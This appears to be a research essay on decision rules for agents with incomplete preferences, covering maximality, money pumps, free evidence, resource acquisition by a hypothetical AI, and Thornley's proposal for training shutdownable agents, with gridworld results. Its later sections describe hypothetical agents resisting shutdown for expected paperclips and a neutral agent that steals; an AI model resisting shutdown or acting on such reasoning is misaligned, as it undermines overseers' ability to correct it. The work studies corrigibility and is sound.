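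However, no mixture is better than g at every probability assignment in the set. The safe option alone ties with g at some assignments, and adding any share of the gamble makes the mixture worse than g at others, where p₁ is below 0.2 and p₂ is almost 2p₁. The strict form of maximality therefore permits g, but the weak form rules it out because the safe option is never worse and usually better. If the set also included the probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, at which all three options tie, g would become E-admissible, but maximality would still permit the same options on every menu.

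These exceptions do not affect the coin or the lawyer, because the weighted averages of two functions form a closed set.

### Every function and its negative

Maximality permits every plan when the set of utility functions is unrestricted. Such a set contains the negative of each function in it, which reverses that function's ranking. If one plan is better than another on u, it is worse on −u, so no plan can dominate another, even weakly.

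This holds even for resources that raise the best attainable value on every non-flat function. With the lawyer's help, the council's best attainable value rises from 7.5 to 9 on u₁ and from −6 to −4.8 on −u₁. But the first gain comes from applying for the clinic and the second from applying for the library. On −u₁, applying for the clinic is worth −9 with the lawyer and −7.5 without. Drawing lots between plans does not help, because any gain on u₁ is an equal loss on −u₁.

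Whether E-admissibility requires accepting the lawyer depends on whether flat utility functions are admissible. The equal average of u₁ and −u₁ is zero for every outcome, so every plan ties for best on it. If that flat function is admissible, E-admissibility permits every plan, as maximality does. If we exclude flat functions, as Tarsney does, the set is no longer convex and the theorem does not apply. E-admissibility then requires accepting the lawyer, because doing so brings a gain on every non-flat function, while maximality still permits every plan.

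Tarsney's random agent has one of these functions and accepts the lawyer unless that function is flat. Maximality permits an agent that has all of them at once to refuse. This second agent is an extreme case, because it has no strict preference between any two lotteries, but it shows that a resource can be worth acquiring for an agent with any one non-flat utility function without being required for an agent that has all of those functions.

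### Whether it is reasonable to decline the coin

Levi objects that maximality allows choices that are not best on any admissible way of evaluating the options. The coin example supports this objection, because taking the coin and buying either apples or books will turn out better than declining it, however the person eventually weighs the two. Being undecided about how to spend the coin gives the person no reason to refuse it.

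Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, defends maximality with a principle called Union Consistency, which says that an option permissible in each of two menus should also be permissible when the menus are combined. If a diner would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, steak should still be acceptable when all three are available. E-admissibility violates this principle. In Bradley's example, one bet on a coin of unknown bias wins £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and another does the reverse. E-admissibility permits refusing either bet when it is offered alone, but forbids refusing both when both are offered.

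In the same way, E-admissibility lets the person decline a coin that buys only apples, or one that buys only books, but not a coin that can buy either. This seems less odd than the restaurant case, because a coin with two uses is better than a coin with one. A defender of maximality can reply that the person will still make only one purchase, and could reasonably have refused that purchase, whichever it is.

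The rules also differ over mixtures that are not available. Seidenfeld and colleagues adopt an axiom that an option that is unacceptable when the agent can mix its options is still unacceptable when it cannot. On this view, the person should take the coin even if tossing it is forbidden, because declining would be wrong if tossing were allowed. Bradley rejects this axiom and asks why it should matter that an option would be a bad choice from some larger set.

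De Bock's background axioms yield E-admissibility when combined with a condition about mixtures, and maximality when combined with the condition that choices reduce to pairwise comparisons. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) gives another argument for the mixture condition. Under its assumptions, anyone who makes certain judgements that two uncertain quantities are independent must follow E-admissibility when choosing between bets on one of them.

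One of Bradley's two further complaints about E-admissibility, as its supporters use it, is that it can permit a weakly dominated option. Suppose a coin might have any bias, and someone must choose between a bet that pays £1 if the next toss is heads and a bet that pays £1 if the next ten tosses are all heads. The second bet is never better than the first, but the two are equally good if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, so both are E-admissible. Bradley therefore also removes weakly dominated options.

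The other complaint is about Levi's method of choosing among several E-admissible options, which is to pick the one with the best worst case. Between a sure £3 and a bet that pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, this method selects the £3. Now add a bet that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. Whatever the coin's bias, one of the two bets is now better than the £3, so the £3 is not E-admissible and the method selects the £10 bet. Adding an option that the person does not choose reverses the choice between the other two. This is an objection to the tie-break, and E-admissibility without it still requires taking the coin.

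Bradley concedes that maximality is very permissive. If the bet on ten heads paid a penny more whatever happened, both maximality and E-admissibility would permit it, although it would still be a poor choice at most biases. Bradley therefore treats maximality as a necessary but not sufficient condition on rational choice, so permission to decline the coin is not a recommendation to decline it.

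## How later choices can turn extra options into a loss

The proof that extra options are never worse takes the best option in the larger set separately for each utility function. But an undecided agent who takes the coin makes only one choice about how to spend it. Under the maximality rule, the agent may choose any undominated option, which may be worse according to some utility function than what the agent could have had by declining the coin.

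### A loss on one function and a loss on both

Suppose a person can take the hospital post X, worth 3 on u₁ and 1 on u₂, but not the school post Y, worth 1 on u₁ and 3 on u₂, because the school hires only licensed teachers. A free teaching licence would add Y and remove nothing, so the best attainable value would stay at 3 on u₁ and rise from 1 to 3 on u₂. But the maximality rule would then permit either post, because neither is better on both utility functions. If the person chose the school, they would get 1 on u₁ instead of the 3 they would have got without the licence.

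Suppose the person starts with X+ and gains the right to swap posts twice, first from X+ to Y and later from Y to X. The rule permits the first swap because X+ doesn't dominate Y, and it permits the second because Y doesn't dominate X. After both swaps, the person has X, which is 0.2 lower than X+ on each utility function.

The second loss is more troubling than the first because the person who swaps twice ends up with a dominated post, even though the rule permitted each swap. In the first case, the person with the licence gains on u₂ and ends up with a post that nothing available dominates.

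Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes pumps that force an agent into a loss from pumps that only permit one. The two swaps are the second kind, since the person could have refused either. Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, even an agent that never looks ahead can't be forced into a loss, as long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Preferences that come from a set of utility functions never contain such a cycle.

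### Choosing step by step, by prediction or by plan

Kikuti and colleagues describe three ways of handling a series of choices. A myopic agent makes each choice without regard to later ones. A consequentialist agent, which other writers call sophisticated, predicts its later choices and takes them as given. A resolute agent compares complete plans at the start and then carries one out. Consequentialist and resolute agents make the same choices if they have one utility function and one probability distribution, but they can choose differently if they are undecided.

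Myopic choice gives the least protection, because it permits both swaps and can also miss clear gains. If the hospital would rehire the person with the bonus, but only after they resign and spend a day with no post, which is worth (0, 0), a myopic agent refuses to resign. An agent that predicts its own choices resigns, because it knows it will take X+ the next day.

Prediction is harder when the agent can't tell which of several undominated options it will pick. Bradley and Steele (2016) propose a way to handle this in *Can free evidence be bad?*, using a set of probability distributions and a single utility function, though they expect their results to extend to sets of utility functions. Each function gives an act a set of values, one for each way the permissible later choices might go. One act dominates another only if, on every function, its lowest value is above the other's highest.

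On this method, accepting the licence is worth 1 or 3 on each function, and declining it is worth 3 on u₁ and 1 on u₂. Neither act dominates, so the person may do either. For the person with X+, the first swap leads to 1 or 3 on u₁, both below the 3.2 from staying. On u₂ it leads to 3 or 1, and 3 is above the 1.2 from staying. The method therefore permits the first swap and, once the person has Y, the second one too, even if the person foresees the loss.

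The method even permits the person to give up utility to avoid the licence. If refusing it lowers utility by 0.1 on both functions, they end up with (2.9, 0.9). Accepting might leave u₁ at 1, so it doesn't dominate refusing. The method permits any such loss up to 2.

It also weakens the case for acquiring the coin that buys apples or books. If the coin can also buy two apples and two books together, an agent that can commit to that purchase must take the coin. But taking the coin is optional for an agent that only predicts its choices, because it may buy three apples and end up with (3, 0), or buy three books and end up with (0, 3), since neither purchase is dominated.

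Bradley and Steele defend their method by comparing an undecided person to a committee with one member for each utility function. The u₁ member would welcome the licence if that member alone could choose the post afterwards. But the whole committee will choose, so the u₁ member has to allow for the possibility that it picks the school. They compare this to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he will do when he hears the sirens. The comparison is imperfect because the sirens change what Odysseus wants, while the preferences of the person choosing between the posts stay the same.

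A resolute agent avoids the double swap because staying put, a plan worth (3.2, 1.2), dominates swapping twice, a plan worth (3, 1). The table lists where each kind of agent may end up. In the last row, the person starts with X and may swap it for Y, then swap Y for X+.

| Situation | Myopic | Predicting | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with a free licence on offer | X or Y | X or Y | X or Y |
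| X+, then Y, then X | X+, Y or X | X+, Y or X | X+ or Y |
| X, then Y, then X+ | X, Y or X+ | X, Y or X+ | Y or X+ |

In the last row, a resolute agent must even make the first swap, because keeping X is worse on both utility functions than the plan that ends with X+. But being resolute makes no difference in the first row. A resolute agent may accept the licence, plan to take the school post and then take it, in which case u₁ still falls from 3 to 1.

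Kikuti and colleagues reject resolute choice for two reasons. An agent with limited time can't compare every plan at the start, and a resolute agent may have to act against its current preferences, so its choices no longer reveal what it prefers. The first reason is serious for large problems. The second is weak here because an undominated plan never requires an agent to choose a dominated option later. If it did, replacing that one choice would improve the plan according to every admissible utility function, so the plan would have been dominated from the start. This assumes that the choice has some chance of arising and that changing it doesn't alter the probabilities of earlier events. Someone who planned to move to the school and stay there just has to keep Y, even though they could swap it for X.

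### Dynamic strong maximality

Petersen turns this observation into a rule. It builds on Strong Maximality, Richard Bradley's variant for preferences that may violate transitivity, which agrees with the weak form of the ordinary rule when preferences come from a set of utility functions. Petersen's version, dynamic strong maximality, permits a plan at a given point under two conditions:

- The plan survives Strong Maximality among the plans still available at that point.
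- No other surviving plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

After the swap from X+ to Y, the first condition permits both keeping Y and moving on to X. But the second condition excludes X, because X was dominated at the start and Y was not. The second condition only breaks ties among options that the agent could choose anyway.

Petersen proves that if the agent knows the whole decision tree and no outcome depends on chance, it can reach every outcome that was undominated at the start, and no others. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

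Petersen extends the result to choices that involve chance, under three assumptions: the agent's preferences stay the same, it values a plan by the probability-weighted average of its branches, and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The last assumption excludes Gallow's case in which programmers predict whether Sia will hand back a paperclip. Petersen also gives a version that works backwards from the end of the decision tree and doesn't need the last assumption.

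Chance makes plans harder to keep to. Suppose the council plans to toss a coin and build the clinic on heads and the library on tails, which is worth (7, 7), but can still build the hall after the toss. Whichever way the coin lands, the hall is neither better nor worse than the planned building. A council that chooses afresh after the toss may therefore build the hall either way. The hall is worth (6, 6), so the original plan dominates it.

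Building the hall after heads isn't always a mistake, though. Building the hall on heads and the library on tails is worth (5, 8), which no plan dominates. So whether the council may build the hall after heads depends on what it would have done after tails, not only on the buildings still available. It can avoid the dominated plan by remembering what it planned for both outcomes, or by always building what the coin selects.

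Lederman rejects the council's initial preference for the toss and so would see no loss to avoid. Anyone who agrees will think that plan-level choice is too demanding when chance is involved, but this objection doesn't apply to the double swap, where every outcome is certain.

### Does the agent end up with complete preferences?

An agent that follows a plan through a long series of choices may come to look as if it has a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. In their main example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

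| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose there is an even chance that they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, or have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep whatever they have, which is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If they agree in advance to waive both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, worth an average of 2 to John and 2.5 to David. Both gain because their chance of anchovy is still one half, but the other half is now pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

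Wentworth and Lorell think this is possible whenever one option, X+, is better than another, X, and a third, Y, is incomparable with both. The agent can agree to accept swaps from X to Y with one probability and swaps from Y to X+ with another. The first swap makes Y more common and the second makes it rarer, so the agent can choose probabilities that leave the frequency of Y unchanged. Overall, X+ then becomes more common and X rarer. If preferences contain no such trio, a utility function can represent them. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only agents that already maximise a utility function have no reason to change their preferences.

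Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch of an argument and list several gaps in it. For example, John and David need to expect the same offers. John and David also look ahead when they make their agreement but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell call this inconsistent, though they think it could happen if a designer or a training process set an agent's preferences in advance.

Petersen denies that incomplete preferences lead to dominated behaviour, and the pizza example supports this. The loss comes from refusing every swap between incomparable toppings. Suppose one agent chooses among plans and has John's and David's utilities as its two utility functions. Refusing both swaps is worth (1.5, 2) and accepting both is worth (2, 2.5), so maximality forbids refusing both. It permits the other three plans: accepting both swaps, accepting only anchovy, worth (1, 3), and accepting only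 pepperoni, worth (2.5, 1.5). The agent therefore avoids the loss without completing its preferences.

Even after an agent has chosen a plan, its past choice of Y over X doesn't stop it from choosing X in the future. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could equally well have gone to the water.

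Someone who shares Wentworth and Lorell's worry can reply that an agent committed to accepting both pizza swaps acts exactly like one that ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third, so it has completed its preferences at the start instead of gradually. This correctly describes the agent's observable behavior while it follows that plan. But an observer couldn't have predicted the plan from the agent's preferences, and another agent with the same preferences could follow a different one. We therefore need the full set of permissible plans to know whether an agent must acquire a resource, though a particular agent's current plan may be more useful for predicting what it will do next.

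The dispute matters in practice because the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that shut down without resistance. If such a system's preferences became complete as it made more choices, the design could fail.

Petersen concedes that something like this can happen when an agent meets options it had never considered. Suppose the person trades X+ for Y and then receives an unexpected offer to swap Y for X. Under an extended version of Petersen's rule, they refuse, because accepting would leave them worse off than if they had kept X+. They therefore choose Y over X, although they can't rank the two.

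Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. Suppose that options fall into groups, and that two options are comparable only if they belong to the same group. The best option in each group then always remains permissible, so the agent never comes to favour one group's best option over another's. But the proof covers only trees without chance events, and it assumes that two options comparable with a third are comparable with each other. Large bonuses break this assumption. The hospital post with eleven bonuses, worth (5.2, 3.2), is better than both X and Y, yet X and Y are not comparable with each other. Adding money to an option can often make it comparable with others in this way, so the limit may not hold in many choices about resources.

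### Paying to avoid free evidence

Free information is also an extra option. By Good's theorem, taking it is never worse than declining it for an agent with one utility function and one probability distribution. This can fail for an undecided agent like the council. If the free survey finds firm ground, the council may build either the clinic or the hall. If it would choose the clinic, taking the survey lowers u₂ from 6 to 5, just as it would if the law required the council to build the clinic.

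Bradley and Steele study a case in which the person is unsure only about facts. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

Before the person learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is one half however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 1. Once they learn the urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation". Someone who always chooses the act with the best worst case would then refuse the bet and get 0. Expecting this, they would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

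Maximality doesn't require such a payment. For a committee member who is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, learning is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on which urns, if any, the committee later bets on. Paying a small amount d to stay ignorant is worth 1 − d, which lies between the lowest and highest of these values, so neither act dominates the other.

The general result is that maximality may permit an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. Bradley and Steele assume that the agent has one utility function, updates each probability distribution by conditioning on what it learns, and predicts but doesn't control its later choices. They also assume that there is a single later decision, and that the evidence changes neither the available acts nor the value of their outcomes. Under the last condition, learning who the murderer is in a detective novel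 doesn't count as free evidence, because it makes the novel less fun to read.

Bradley and Steele think that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better. A rule that keeps preferences complete has to give up independence, which can make an agent prefer to pay to stay ignorant. They conclude that it is enough if a rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence.

This conclusion depends on the agent being unable to control its later choice. An agent that can commit to a plan can learn which urn it is and bet regardless. That plan is worth 1 however the marbles are divided, so it dominates paying to stay ignorant. Maximality therefore forbids the payment when the agent chooses between whole plans.

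Others had found the problem earlier. Bradley and Steele credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld's *Is ignorance bliss?* (2008) with a similar decision problem, in which an agent with imprecise probabilities effectively pays to avoid free evidence. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, also represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, and argue that an agent can be better off ignoring information even when it is relevant to the prediction. In part of their analysis, ignoring it helps because it prevents dilation.

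### When an undecided agent values commitment

Maximality with prediction permits the person to refuse the licence but gives them no positive reason to do so. Danan, Guerdjikova and Zimper (2012) describe someone who does have a reason in *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment*. They make three assumptions about a person who chooses a menu first and an item from it later:

- The person is uncertain what their later preferences will be, and expects to remain uncertain when they choose the item.
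- They dislike having to choose between items that they can't rank with certainty.
- They ignore any item that is worse than another whatever their later preferences turn out to be.

Such a person prefers menus with fewer undominated items, because they fear picking the one that turns out to be worst. If u₁ and u₂ are the two possible later preferences, the hospital post alone is worth 3 or 1. A choice between the hospital and the school is worth only 1 in either case, because the person assumes they will pick the wrong post. They would therefore refuse the licence. But they don't mind adding X to a menu that contains X+, because they would never choose X.

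The people Kreps described would accept the licence, because they know what they want by the time they choose an item.

The fear of choosing wrongly makes sense only if there is something to be wrong about. Someone who later discovers that u₁ was their true utility function can regret having taken the school post. But the argument for commitment doesn't carry over directly to someone whose preferences are unsettled, because they will make no such discovery.

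*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming a different attitude to doubt. Its agent can't rank some options but follows Cautious Deferral, a rule of leaving its options open whenever it is in doubt. Under standard independence and continuity assumptions, even the slightest indecision then makes the agent prefer flexibility, so it would accept the licence. Whether an indecisive agent welcomes extra options therefore depends on a further assumption about how it responds to doubt.

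### A permissible plan that acquires

With inclusion and plan-level choice, at least one plan that acquires the resource is always permissible. Any permissible plan either acquires the resource or declines it. If it declines, inclusion guarantees that some acquiring plan yields the same lottery. The two plans then have the same expected utility under every admissible utility function, so any plan that dominates one also dominates the other, and the acquiring plan is permissible too. This argument holds for both the strict and weak forms of the rule.

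An agent that only predicts its later choices is also never required to decline, provided it faces a single later decision and follows the strict form. For any function u, the option that is best on u after acquiring is undominated, so the agent may choose it. The highest value that acquiring might have on u is therefore at least as high as the value of any option available after declining, so declining can't dominate acquiring in Bradley and Steele's sense.

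Neither guarantee rules out a loss on some utility functions, because the agent may permissibly acquire the resource and then use it in a way that is worse according to those functions. A person who wants to be sure that getting the teaching licence doesn't leave them worse off according to u₁ has to plan to take the hospital post even with the licence, and follow through.

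## Acquisition costs and the utility function that gains least

Inclusion guarantees that some plan that acquires a resource is permissible, but only if acquiring it costs nothing. Acquiring most resources takes money or time, or risks failure, so an agent that acquires one can no longer get exactly the outcomes it could have had by declining. Whether the resource is still worth having depends on the size of the cost, and can differ from one utility function to another.

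### Comparing the cost with the gain

For a utility function u, the gain from a resource is u(A) − u(D), the best attainable value after acquiring it for free minus the best attainable value after declining it. Suppose that paying for the resource lowers the best attainable value after acquiring by k(u). Acquisition is then never worse if and only if

k(u) ≤ u(A) − u(D) for every admissible u.

The surplus is the gain minus the cost. If it is negative for even one admissible utility function, the condition fails, however large the surplus is for the others.

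Suppose the council's planning lawyer now charges a fee. Hiring the lawyer raises the council's chance of getting the building it applies for from 50 to 80 per cent, but to pay the fee, the council must give up a garden that would add 1 to the utility of any building.

| Function | Gain from the lawyer | Cost of the fee | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| u₂ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal average of u₁ and u₂ | 0.15 | 1 | −0.85 |

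The average gives the clinic and the library 7 each and the hall 6. Which building goes up makes little difference on this function, so more control over the choice is worth little. Hiring the lawyer is never worse if only u₁ and u₂ are admissible, but if their averages are admissible too, it is worse on some of them. Either way, hiring is optional, because applying for the clinic without the lawyer is worth (8.5, 7), and no application made with the lawyer beats that on both functions, even if the council draws lots.

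Because each utility function can be rescaled separately, only the sign of a surplus is meaningful. To find which function gains least, we must measure the cost in a unit that all the functions share, such as dollars or a probability of failure. Each function then has a break-even cost, and the lowest of these is the most the agent can accept before acquisition becomes worse on some function.

### Costs under inclusion and interiority

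The neighbour's free strip of land brings no gain on u₁, so its break-even price on that function is zero. If the neighbour asks for anything that matters on u₁, accepting the strip is worse on that function than declining it.

When D is contained in A but not in A's interior, the resource brings no gain under at least one utility function. D then touches the boundary of A at some lottery d, and a straight line through d has all of A on one side. A function whose lines of equal utility run parallel to that line, with utility falling towards A, reaches its maximum over A at d. Since d is available without the resource, the gain is zero. This function need not be admissible, so an agent may still have a positive gain under every function it admits.

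Tarsney considers an agent that can either keep the smaller option set or accept a risk p of some bad outcome for a chance 1 − p of getting the larger set. Under interiority, every agent with a non-constant utility function takes the risk if p is small enough. Under inclusion, an agent may or may not take the risk, but no agent would run a risk to get the smaller set.

With finitely many outcomes, a single limit for "small enough" works for every function, because the gain never gets arbitrarily close to zero when we rescale every non-constant function to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the lawyer is free again but misses the deadline with probability p, in which case the authority builds a hall. No non-constant function over the three buildings has a lower limit on p than the one that values the clinic and the library at 1 and the hall at 0. Its expected value is 0.75 without the lawyer and 0.9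 × (1 − p) with the lawyer, so hiring is no worse as long as p is at most 1/6.

Interiority fails if a missed deadline leaves the plot empty instead of leading to one of the three buildings, because the empty plot is a fourth outcome that the council never risks when it applies alone. Under a utility function that values every building at 1 and an empty plot at 0, the lawyer then adds no benefit, so any risk of an empty plot makes hiring the lawyer worse than applying alone.

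### Required, optional and forbidden

Suppose an agent ranks outcome a first and outcome c last, but has not settled how good outcome b is. Its utility functions assign 1 to a, x to b and 0 to c, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent declines a resource, each outcome has a one-third chance, so declining has an expected utility of (1 + x)/3. If it acquires the resource, it can secure a, but the attempt fails with probability p and then yields c. Acquiring therefore has an expected utility of 1 − p, whatever x is.

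Acquiring is better when 1 − p > (1 + x)/3, which rearranges to p < (2 − x)/3. The right-hand side is the break-even risk:

| x | Value of declining | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Acquiring gains least on the function with x = 1, where b is as good as a and declining already gives a two-thirds chance of an ideal outcome. If p is below 1/3, acquiring is better even on this function, so it is better on all of them and is required. If p is above 2/3, declining is better even on the function with x = 0, where only a has any value, so acquiring is forbidden. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, acquiring is better on some functions and worse on others, so it is optional.

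At exactly 1/3, the two choices tie on x = 1 and acquiring is better on every other function, so the weak form of the maximality rule requires acquiring. At exactly 2/3, the weak form forbids it. The strict form leaves acquiring optional at both values.

The range of costs at which acquiring is optional shrinks as the agent settles how good b is. If x lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit h, acquiring is required at costs below (2 − h)/3 and forbidden at costs above (2 − l)/3, so the optional range is (h − l)/3 wide.

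| Range of x | Required below | Forbidden above | Width of optional band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 exactly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Ruling out high values of x raises the highest risk at which acquiring is required, because it removes the utility functions that gain least. Ruling out low values doesn't change that threshold; it only lowers the risk at which acquiring becomes forbidden.

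The thresholds are this simple because one plan, going for a, suits every utility function. If each function needs a different plan, as with the coin that buys apples or books, satisfying the least-gain condition does not guarantee dominance.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In this example, control over the outcome is useful under every admissible utility function, since a successful attempt is worth 1 and declining is worth at most 2/3. But if the risk of failure is above 2/3, trying to gain control is not worthwhile under any of them.

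Gallow thinks that arguments about AI often move from the claim that resources would be useful to an AI to the claim that the AI has reason to pursue them. The first claim doesn't establish the second, even for Sia, the AI with unknown desires. When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire resources, they could mean either. The claim about usefulness is easier to establish, but only the claim about pursuit predicts what Sia will do, and it depends on the costs, the chance of failure and Sia's other options. For example, if Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery.

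Whether something is a cost also depends on what the agent wants. A failed attempt is a cost in the example only because every admissible function ranks c last, and an agent that ranked c first would welcome the failure.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at so little cost that the distinction would stop mattering. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that Sia's costs are low means assuming something about Sia's desires, which were supposed to be unknown.

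That reply works well for costs such as delay, which might matter enormously to Sia or not at all. It is less convincing for the risk of failure, which depends largely on what Sia can do, because a more capable agent should fail less often at most things, whatever it wants.

But capability can also reduce the gain. Suppose a more capable agent can get a with probability 0.9 without the resource, and b or c with probability 0.05 each. Declining is then worth 0.9 + 0.05x, and acquiring is required only if the risk of failure is below 5 per cent, rather than 33 per cent as before. So a more capable agent is likelier to acquire a resource only if the costs of acquiring it fall faster than the gains. If Sia can already fetch the milk by the quickest possible route, the gain is zero, so even a one-second delay outweighs it.

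### Agents that do not pay to avoid shutdown

Staying in operation is a resource too. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes using incomplete preferences to prevent AI systems from incurring costs to stay in operation.

A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Thornley wants developers to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent might prefer a trajectory with more paperclips to another of the same length with fewer, but it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

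An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference about when shutdown comes only if it is exactly indifferent. A small improvement to the longer life would then incline it to resist shutdown, and a small improvement to the shorter life would incline it to seek shutdown. With incomplete preferences, the lack of preference can survive such improvements, just as the signing bonus doesn't settle the choice between hospital and school. Eleven bonuses did settle that choice, but under POST no improvement is large enough to make trajectories of different lengths comparable.

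Outside training, an agent can rarely choose the length of its trajectory and can usually only change the probabilities of different lengths. In Thornley's main example, the agent cares only about paperclips and can resist shutdown using effort that could have made one more paperclip.

| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
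|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley instead wants agents to satisfy a condition called Neutrality, which applies when two lotteries give some chance to all the same lengths of time before shutdown. If one lottery is at least as good as the other given each length, and better given some length, the agent must choose it. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent allows it. The agent ignores the odds of running longer, so it won't give up any paperclips to improve them.

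This result requires more than incomplete preferences. Suppose each of an agent's utility functions is the number of paperclips plus a bonus k for a late shutdown, where k can be any real number. The agent then has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, as POST requires. The expected utility of resisting minus that of allowing is 0.6 + 0.8k, which is 0.6 when k is 0 and −0.2 when k is −1. Neither option dominates, so the maximality rule permits the agent to resist.

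Thornley rules this out with the further principle that an agent that lacks a preference between some lotteries will not pay to shift probability between them. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. You have no preference among the flavours, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would refuse. If you could have picked a flavour on Monday but let the wheel decide, it would be strange to pay to bias the wheel on Tuesday, when you can't pick.

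Someone with several utility functions could disagree, because a better chance of mint is worth a dollar on a function that strongly favours mint. Thornley's other argument is that training will discourage such payments. For example, an agent that fetches coffee and doesn't care which of two identical cups it gets will lose reward if it bribes the barista for the cup on the right. But the two cups are equally good, not incomparable, so this example supports the principle where it is least controversial. Thornley is designing agents rather than describing rational people, so his argument depends on whether training also discourages such payments when the options are incomparable.

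The last step uses a version of the maximality rule in which the agent picks at random among the options the rule permits. If every way of resisting shutdown is worse, in Neutrality's sense, than some way of allowing it, the agent never resists. Thornley argues that this condition nearly always holds, because the agent could use the time, energy and computing power needed for resisting to pursue what it values directly.

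### Resources that help at every length

Neutrality doesn't stop an agent from acquiring resources. If a tool lets a neutral agent make one more paperclip no matter how long the agent runs, the agent must acquire it. Each length corresponds to a utility function in the least-gain condition. The tool meets that condition because, at every length, its benefit exceeds what the agent gives up to acquire it.

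Investments that pay off only later are harder to evaluate. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares about its user's bank balance can add 1 dollar now, or add nothing now and 3 dollars at the next timestep if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early and investing is better if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't settle which to choose. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and some further assumptions. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up its expected utility conditional on each length, ignoring how likely each length is. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Developers can use training to set how much weight each length gets in this sum.

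Such an agent acts as if it were certain it couldn't change the odds of shutdown. It still protects itself from other dangers. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot will wait for traffic to clear, because being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown and so doesn't shorten the trajectory. Neutrality+ also ranks any two lotteries that give positive probability to the same trajectory lengths. Thornley expects capable agents to face only such choices once deployed, since they will rarely be certain that any length is impossible. Their preferences are then in effect complete. Incompleteness matters during training, because it is how the agent learns to ignore the odds of shutdown.

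Ignoring the odds of shutdown can make an agent reckless. Suppose it can earn its user 1 dollar by working or 2 dollars by stealing. It will earn another 100 dollars if it is still running at the next timestep, and the chance of that is 99 per cent if it works and 1 per cent if it steals. Stealing yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so Neutrality requires the agent to steal, although this lowers the user's expected gain from 100 dollars to 3. Thornley accepts this drawback but replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about stealing.

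### Experiments with gridworlds and language models

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tests a way of training for POST on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. In the main example, a run lasts 4 timesteps, or 8 if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

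The agent plays a series of 64 runs and earns less for lengths it has already chosen often. On the second run, its reward is multiplied by about 0.95 if it repeats its first length and by about 1.05 if it switches. But the agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't alternate on purpose. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can in the time available.

The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for an even split. Usefulness was the share of coins the agent collected out of those available at the length it chose. After 131,072 runs, agents trained this way averaged 0.99 on neutrality and 0.90 on usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time and averaged 0.20 on neutrality and 0.94 on usefulness.

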